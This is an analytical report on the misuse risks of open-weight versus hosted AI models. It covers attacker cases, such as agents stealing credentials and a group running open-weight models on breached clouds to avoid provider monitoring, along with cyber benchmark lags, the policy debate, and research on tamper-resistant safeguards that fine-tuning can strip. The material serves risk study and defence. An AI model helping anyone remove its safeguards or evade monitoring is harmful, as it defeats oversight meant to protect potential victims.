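Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines evidence from Google's Gemini model with investigations of break-ins and research into attackers' tools. Google can therefore check a wider range of evidence than a provider that sees only its own model's logs.

Criminals planned to attack many systems with a program that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The flaw let someone who already had valid login details skip the second login check. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and believes this may have prevented the attack.

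Google has high confidence that the criminals used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw. It does not identify the model but doesn't believe it was Gemini. The program contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which are good evidence that a model wrote the code. They are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the program. Google also argues that the flaw came from a mistaken assumption in the tool's logic, a kind of error that language models are better at spotting than traditional scanners. Anyone could inspect the tool's source code for free, but the unknown flaw and valid login details were scarce.

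Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a suspected China-linked attacker use agent frameworks against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Other attackers experimented with a public skill built from more than 85,000 recorded software vulnerabilities. Some groups pooled accounts for premium hosted models, which suggests the best models were harder to get than the software around them. But Google found the most common use was still ordinary research and troubleshooting.

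Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports Google's September findings on a case from the second quarter of 2026. An attacker who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials from other organisations in less than six hours. The agents managed the search for weaknesses and fixed problems as they worked. The attacker ran the campaign from the victim's cloud and so didn't need to supply those computers. Google described the cost of premium models and powerful computers as one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI.

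In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. By November it had found a system that could discover and exploit weaknesses without human involvement in those stages. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that this was the first such system Google had identified in attackers' possession. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* adds that Google distinguished this from an attack that is autonomous at every stage. Google found the system on an exposed server, whose contents indicated an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, though this is weaker evidence than a confirmed break-in. The software updates the system analysed were easy to obtain, but the system still needed access to several AI models.

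Public agent frameworks had become more common. Google saw attackers use or test several, and tracked a customised version of one that scanned organisations across Asia between late August and early October. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that most attackers still exploited known weaknesses, but much faster and on a larger scale.

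Google's cases make Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more plausible, because they include agents doing similar work and some do not rely on Claude's logs. They do not confirm how many organisations GTG-1002 attacked or how much of the work Claude did.

### Cases with open-weight models

Few public cases clearly involve open-weight models. The best documented case involves UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group that has targeted academic, medical and military research. Google suspects that the group installed open-weight models in cloud systems it had already broken into. Such a model could run on the victim's computers without sending requests to an outside provider, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. SiliconANGLE reports that this kept the group's requests away from the monitoring on commercial APIs.

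In this case the model was free, but the computing power to run it was scarce. GTG-1002 needed no powerful computers of its own, but Anthropic could monitor its requests. UNC6508 could avoid such monitoring only if it found computers that could run its own model, and the victim's security staff might still have noticed the extra computing.

Reports on malware give less detail. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* (2025) lists the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder among the models that malicious programs used to generate code while running. ynet's Hebrew news report *גוגל* describes attackers using DeepSeek-Coder, another open-weight model, to develop malware. A model's name does not show whether the attacker ran it locally or through a hosting company that could close the account.

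### Who can see misuse

Most documented criminal activity has used hosted models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security institute. The cases above also used hosted models. But hosted models are much easier to monitor, so the record probably understates the use of open-weight models.

This effect could be large. Suppose attackers carry out 100 operations with hosted models and 100 with open-weight models on their own computers. If investigators identify the model in 40% of the hosted operations and 5% of the others, the public record will contain 40 hosted cases and 5 open-weight cases. Hosted models will account for 89% of the record, even though attackers used them in half of the operations. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

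Some evidence suggests that many attackers prefer hosted models. They steal API keys and pool accounts, although they could download an open-weight model for free. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days while trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic reports that every attempt failed. People are unlikely to take such trouble if a free download would work equally well. But these cases involve only attackers who wanted hosted models, so they can't show how many others were satisfied with open-weight ones.

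The way investigators discovered each case also affects what they could learn about the model.

| Case | Free or easy to get | Scarce | How investigators found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Security tools and MCP | Claude and skilled operators | Anthropic monitored its own accounts |
| Activist's campaign in Europe | Agent framework | Access to Claude, through stolen keys | Anthropic monitored use of Claude |
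| Biological research | Scientific literature | Laboratories, live viruses and, in part, Claude | Anthropic screened requests and investigated accounts |
| Criminals' unknown software flaw | The target's source code | The flaw and valid login details | Google examined the attackers' program |
| Six-hour credential theft | No free component identified | Premium model access and cloud computers | Google's Mandiant unit investigated the break-in |
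| UNC6508 | Open-weight model | Computing power | Google researched activity in breached cloud systems |
| Automated system aimed at French websites | Published software updates | Access to several AI models | Google found an exposed server |

Providers also choose which cases to publish, and they can't follow an operation once it moves to another company's model. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so their number doesn't measure how common misuse is. In its 2025 account, Anthropic said it could see only the use of Claude, but suggested that attackers probably used other leading models in similar ways.

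Companies that investigate break-ins can find attacks no matter which model the attacker used. But they often see only the damage and the files left behind, which may not identify the model, as in the case of the unknown software flaw. Exposed servers can reveal more, but mostly about careless attackers. If a careful group runs an open-weight model on its own computers and leaves none of its working files on the victim's systems, investigators may record the attack as an ordinary one and never learn that the group used AI.

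## How much open availability adds to the danger

Researchers try to estimate the marginal risk of publishing model weights, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing technology already allows. Even a complete record of attacks would not show this, because some attackers would have succeeded anyway with a hosted model, or with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools. If 100 break-ins a year would happen anyway and 110 happen after a model's release, the marginal risk is 10 break-ins a year, even if attackers used the model in 60 of the 110.

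### Estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing how much an open model adds to a danger. If the worry is that criminals will use an open-weight model to break into small companies, the analyst first specifies who would attack and how. The next two steps are to estimate how often such criminals already succeed without the model and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds to the harm, such as an experiment that compares people with and without it. Finally, the analyst judges how easily defenders could respond to the added harm and lists the assumptions behind the estimate. The paper concluded that research at the time was too limited to establish how much open models added.

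In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration applied the same idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Those conclusions are now mainly of historical interest because they predate almost all the agents described so far.

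The method can miss harm that builds up over successive releases. Suppose each of ten new models makes a certain kind of attack 5% more harmful than it was with the previous model. A reviewer who compares each release only with the last one may approve all ten because each increase is small. Together, the increases raise the harm by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The reviewer would notice this rise by comparing every release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023.

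A fixed baseline can mislead too. By the time the tenth model is reviewed, people have already downloaded the first nine. Refusing the tenth would prevent only the last increase, about 8 of the 63 percentage points, and not even that if another developer released an equally capable model a month later. A fixed baseline is useful for judging a policy of approving every model, but a decision about a single model is better informed by comparing it with the last release.

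Hosted models complicate the choice of baseline. An open-weight release adds little danger if anyone with a stolen API key can already get the same help from a hosted model, but a lot if the hosted model's safeguards stop most attackers. Much therefore depends on how soon open-weight models can match the capabilities of the best hosted ones.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and hosted models as a lag in months. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a general index, finds the first hosted model that scored at least as high, and counts the months between the two releases. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. But the best hosted model, Claude Fable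 5, scored 60. The lag can be short even when the gap in ability is wide, if hosted models have just improved quickly.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models using its own index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. The average gap in the May analysis was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Individual scores are uncertain by a similar amount. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 152, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap. Errors that affect all models alike partly cancel out in a comparison, but a change from three months to four is too small to show that open-weight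 models are falling further behind.

General scores don't show how useful a model is to an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that more directly in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, at four levels of difficulty, from tasks a data analyst might manage to tasks that require an expert. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

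AISI also ran the models as agents in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. Together the tests give a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

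These figures could be slightly too high, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. They are also a poor guide to the next generation, because the hosted models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and the test doesn't show how soon open-weight models will repeat them.

Marginal risk depends on a model's price as well as its ability. At advertised prices, one long run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can accept a weaker model can afford about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

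The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cyber abilities, but matched only GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall abilities. The choice of test made a large difference. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, it scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Developers can train models on public questions, even by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle new problems.

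| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag behind hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, all abilities, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber abilities, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |

### Kimi K3 and later models

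The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched a stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two government institutes' joint tests of the model. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's JavaScript, it never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best US models reached that outcome for 20 of the flaws on average.

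Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, only about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The lag behind hosted models therefore looks short if an attacker needs only one success. It looks much longer if the attacker needs reliability, since the best hosted models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. With a 10% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries ten independent times has a 65% chance of at least one success. That chance would be lower on a real network, where failed attempts might alert somebody, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

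Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside test by a security company, reported similar results. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches much better than GLM-5.2, but had no confirmed successes on the hardest set of tasks.

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws, and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, when Epoch AI combined several cyber tests in October, GLM-5.3 stood where hosted models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai claimed a score of 84.5% on a public test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would suggest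 almost no lag. Epoch's estimate is the better guide to the model's overall cyber ability because Z.ai's score came from one test of one skill.

Hosted models have since moved ahead again. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) described tests in a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The two OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one will match it between January and April 2027.

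### The lag as time to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best hosted models can use them to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and no safeguards. But a lag of a few months helps only if people can finish the repairs in that time.

In an invented example, 1,000 hospitals use the same program for patient records, and a new hosted model can find a serious flaw in it. The program's maker, who has access to the model, takes two months to find the flaw and release an update. Hospitals have to test the update before installing it, so only 100 install it each month, and the last one is safe after 12 months. If an open-weight model that can find the same flaw appears after 4 months, 800 hospitals are still exposed. Their remaining months of exposure add up to 3,200 hospital-months. The same calculation can compare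 the effect of a longer lag before the open-weight model appears with that of faster repairs.

| Lag | Hospitals updated per month | Still exposed when the open-weight model appears | Total exposure, in hospital-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 4½ months | 100 | 750 | About 2,800 |
| 7 months | 100 | 500 | 1,250 |
| 4 months | 200 | 600 | 900 |
| 7 months | 200 | 0 | 0 |

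In this example, doubling the speed of installation helps more than adding three months to the lag. Adding half a month, about as long as Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, reduces the exposure by 12% (second row).

In the example, attackers have to find the flaw themselves, but they can also learn of it from the update that fixes it, by comparing the old code with the new. Turning that difference into a working attack used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 18 recent security updates for the Firefox browser, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them without help. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 updates to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

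An open-weight model could do something similar a few months later. A report of 29 October 2026, summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. If attackers had been able to use such a model from the start of the hospital example, the exposure would have begun when the maker released the update in month two, with all 1,000 hospitals unprotected, and would have totalled 5,000 hospital-months. Once attackers have an open-weight model that can exploit updates, the time between a fix's publication and its installation matters more than the lag.

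Secrecy about flaws offers some protection. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). But attackers don't need the report if they can use a model to work out the flaw from the fix itself.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers have directly tested what language models add in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. On the main measure, completing the core sequence of tasks, 5.2% of the group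 with models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the group without.

Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the approximate 95% confidence interval is wide, running from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 7. A rise of 7 points would mean that models doubled the success rate, yet a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference if they had. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the models would have had to raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%.

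The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. None of those differences was statistically significant, but they make a modest benefit more plausible than the main result alone suggests.

The trial compared models with the internet, not open-weight models with hosted ones. It is still relevant to open release because open-weight models have caught up with the models of that period. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of mid-2025, scored 147. But the index measures general ability, and the trial doesn't show how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would add. Tests that examine only a model's answers can't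 show that either. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models, but its test measured how readily and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were correct.

### The dispute over attackers and defenders

Marginal risk also depends on whether defenders gain more from a release than attackers do. This became a public dispute in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by 25 companies and organisations on 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Microsoft and Meta also signed it, and AI Central counted more than 270 signatories within two weeks. OpenAI joined later.

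The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall a released model and altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. With open weights, a defender can adapt the model to its own systems and use it without waiting for a provider's approval. Many independent teams can also look for weaknesses in the model and develop safeguards.

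The signatories add that a company's control doesn't make hosted models safe. Intruders can break into them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If most of the economy relies on a few hosted models, one failure can affect everyone. They compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and has thousands of programmers inspecting and repairing it.

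The comparison with open-source software supports only part of the argument. Programmers who find a flaw in an open-source library can publish a corrected version, and every user who installs it is safer. If researchers find that a model helps with attacks, an attacker has no reason to switch to a corrected one. Outside researchers can still learn a lot from studying the weights, including how to build better safeguards for later models.

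Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing against misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he disputed two of the letter's claims, that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers and that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite "at least as likely".

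Amodei's main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone use widely available materials to quickly make a weapon from a virus that could cause a pandemic. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. A developer who withholds weights can still publish them later, but nobody can take published weights back if the developer was wrong to assume that defenders would benefit. Amodei wanted developers to settle such questions by testing both open and hosted models before release.

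His argument depends on how much a model helps with the practical work. In the trial with novices, access to a model did not clearly help people finish the laboratory tasks, so widely available materials and good advice may not be enough. But the trial used older models, and a trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge might gain much more from a model than a novice would. A single success could do enormous harm.

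Both sides have money at stake. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Fortune* that open-weight models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. AI Central noted that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic's investment in its own models. These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't show which side is right about attack and defence.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

The signatories' best example is the break-in at Hugging Face that same month, where safeguards on hosted models blocked the staff's investigation. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among those models, while The Indian Express says only that the model was probably Claude Fable 5. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

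The staff had to work out what hostile code did, and an attacker who wanted to improve it might have asked for the same help. An appeal to the provider may take too long for a company in the middle of an attack.

The case also shows that a defender doesn't always need a model as strong as the attacker's. The attack came from some of OpenAI's most advanced models. GLM-5.2 was only about as good at cyber tasks as the best hosted models had been four months before its release, but it was still useful for investigating the attack. Stopping the attack while it was under way might have required a stronger model.

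One successful investigation doesn't show that the release of GLM-5.2 made everyone safer, because attackers could use the same weights and we don't know how much they gained. Hugging Face also has unusually skilled staff and the computers to run a large model. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. A provider could also have helped Hugging Face by giving its staff access to a hosted model with fewer restrictions, without making the same abilities available to everyone.

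### Where defence can keep pace

Delangue and Papadatos may both be right about different kinds of systems. Defence is easiest where one organisation controls the software and can update every copy quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after it got access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". A browser has a limited amount of code, and once Mozilla fixes a bug, attackers can no longer find it unless new code brings it back.

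Mozilla is a favourable case, however. It has a skilled security team, it had access to a leading model before attackers did, and most people's browsers update automatically. Even so, GLM-5.3 could exploit the short delay before browsers received an update. A cloud service is better placed because its operator can update its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything.

Hospitals, factories and small firms often depend on equipment they can't switch off for an update, or that its maker no longer updates. For them, a model that is better at finding flaws may only give them a longer list of problems they can't fix. The programmer behind jyn.dev argues that finding and repairing flaws can now go faster than any human team, and that the hard part left is installing the repairs. Organisations with equipment they can't update can still limit the damage by separating old machines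 from the internet, keeping backups and watching for intruders.

How well that works against the newest models is uncertain. The network that GPT-6 Astra took over had many of the recommended protections, but nobody was watching it, and some common Windows protections were off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that a setup error also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test didn't prove that a model could evade a capable security team. Many small firms have no such team, and Haigh still advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

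A laboratory can't send out a vaccine the way Mozilla sends out a browser update. Researchers have to identify the virus, develop and test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. AI may shorten the research, but manufacturing and clinical trials will remain slow. Some defences, such as better ventilation, stocks of protective masks and monitoring of waste water, work against many viruses and can be put in place before a new one appears. But governments have to pay for them years in advance, and the lag between hosted and open-weight models would give only a few months' warning, which is not enough time to build them. An open-weight model that gave substantial help with making a dangerous virus would therefore add much more risk than one that found bugs in a browser, even if both trailed the best hosted models by the same number of months.

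## Safeguards built into models before their weights are released

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model's safeguards have to withstand attempts to remove them by people running it on their own computers. Before publication, the developer can still change what the model knows, test how dangerous an attacker could make it, and withhold the weights if the result is bad.

The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation from May 2026, found that people can cheaply remove the refusals that developers train into open-weight models. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself. They test whether it is gone by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on a relatively small amount of text about the missing subject. They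 count the effort in steps (single adjustments of the weights) or in tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads). A safeguard is tamper-resistant if removing it takes a lot of effort.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

The cheapest approach, called unlearning, is applied to a model that already contains dangerous knowledge. The developer trains the model to do badly on dangerous text while trying to preserve its other abilities. One method, LLMU, worsens the model's predictions on such text, and another, RMU, disrupts the model's internal representation of it.

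Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the removal last. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that has already gone through a form of unlearning and rehearses attacks on it. In each round, the software simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would leave the model as uncertain as possible about dangerous text. For biosecurity, the training minimises this sum over 750 rounds:

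4 × (certainty about dangerous text after a simulated attack) + 1 × (damage to ordinary abilities)

When the researchers used the first term to maximise the attacker's errors instead of the model's uncertainty, the model did badly only for the first few steps of an attack and then quickly recovered.

They tested all three methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The test they used, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions themselves are not dangerous, but a model that can't answer them probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too. They then fine-tuned each model in up to 26 ways, for 500 steps by default. The table shows the biosecurity results, where guessing would score 25%.

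| Method | Score on other subjects | Biosecurity score before fine-tuning | Biosecurity score after fine-tuning | Share of the lost score that came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% | – |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% | 77% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 86% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% |

Unlearning lowered scores on other subjects by less than two points, but most of the knowledge came back. TAR kept most of it out, along with most chemical and cyber knowledge, but lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points across the three fields. Few developers would accept such a loss in a general-purpose model. TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary model, and the score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

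TAR has also performed worse when other researchers tested it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, decided against using it, partly because two other groups had found that it struggled to withstand fine-tuning and made the model less fluent. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best withstand only several hundred. Developers can train a defence only against attacks they think of, and Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found TAR less reliable against some attacks that differed from those in its training. *TamperBench* provides a standard set of nine attacks for comparing defences, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models.

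O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that retrains a model so that dangerous text no longer produces useful internal signals. Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text, not chosen for its biology, quickly made the safeguard ineffective. This is probably because training a model after it has acquired knowledge mostly changes how it uses that knowledge, and leaves much of it in place. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard accidentally.

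### Filtering the training data

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model is never trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for words from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. Over 90% of documents contain too few of these words to need further review. In the second stage, a small model selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

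To be cautious, the researchers skipped the second stage in the main phase of training and removed every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of documents. In the final phase, they tried filtering with and without the second stage. Using it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

The researchers tested the models on the biology part of WMDP. They first had to repair the test, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. On a version that shows the model one answer at a time, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models also withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. The best methods applied after training withstood less than a tenth as much. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But these were weak models without the extra training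 that turns a model into a chatbot or an agent, and a better attack might have recovered more of the dangerous knowledge.

Ten thousand fine-tuning steps also provide less protection than it might seem, because they cost little to run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing, assuming the reported 17 hours on two processors covered all four of O'Brien and colleagues' runs. If each run took that long, the cost would be about $170.

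Suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000, and that truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. But only one person has to do this work. If that person publishes the collection or the fine-tuned model, everyone else can download it. The protection therefore depends less on a typical attacker's resources than on whether anyone able to restore the knowledge is willing to share it.

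Mild filtering may achieve little. OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss and used roughly half as much text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. Once the researchers had stopped both models from refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests. Halving the number of texts on a subject may not remove many facts, since the same fact often appears in several texts.

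Strict filtering of whole documents can remove too much, because one dangerous passage can cause an otherwise harmless paper to be discarded. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses this by filtering individual tokens instead.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the effects of filtering last longer. They filtered medical text out of the training data and repeatedly adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. At 1 billion parameters, bringing the model up to an unfiltered model's level on medical text took over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression reduced performance on the text the researchers wanted to keep, but this trade-off became more favourable in larger models.

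Filtering training data seems to work better for withholding facts than for preventing unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that a model needs precise information to answer a question about virology, but can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost any source. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that filtered models could be too "naive" to notice when someone is using them for harm. This could be a drawback for an agent that deals with strangers, because a model trained without information about a poison may not detect why a customer wants its ingredients. The drawback matters less if the main aim is to stop the model from explaining how to make the poison.

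### Modular training

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to use it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without, but training a large model twice is extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get both versions from a single training run. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic and AE Studio, a technology company.

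A method called GRAM adds a small module for each dual-use subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules always learn from it, but the rest of the model does so only about half the time. Most virology knowledge therefore ends up in the virology modules. During training on ordinary text, the software sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it. The developer can later delete the virology modules and leave the others.

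The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. The researchers scored each model by how much training an ordinary model needed to predict text equally well. A virology score of 0.6, for example, means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. When the researchers deleted a subject's module, GRAM did nearly as badly on that subject as a model that had never trained on it, but stayed close to the ordinary model on general text. The modules added at most 10% to the active parameters in the layers that contained them.

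GRAM did better than filtering when many of the labels were missing. A filter can remove only the virology papers that are labelled. When the researchers deleted half the labels, filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects that filtering was meant to remove, while GRAM scored 0.60. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. But the researchers removed labels at random, and real filters are more likely to miss particular kinds of paper, such as those that use unusual terms.

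The evidence that GRAM resists tampering is weaker than the evidence that filtering does. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. This reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method, but not of GRAM or filtering. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

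Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, models with virology removed fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology. But they add that even after the removal, the larger models still knew more virology than the smaller ones. Whether a model can help someone make a weapon depends on what it can do, not on how far it trails a model of the same size, so the favourable trend doesn't guarantee that a very large model would be safe.

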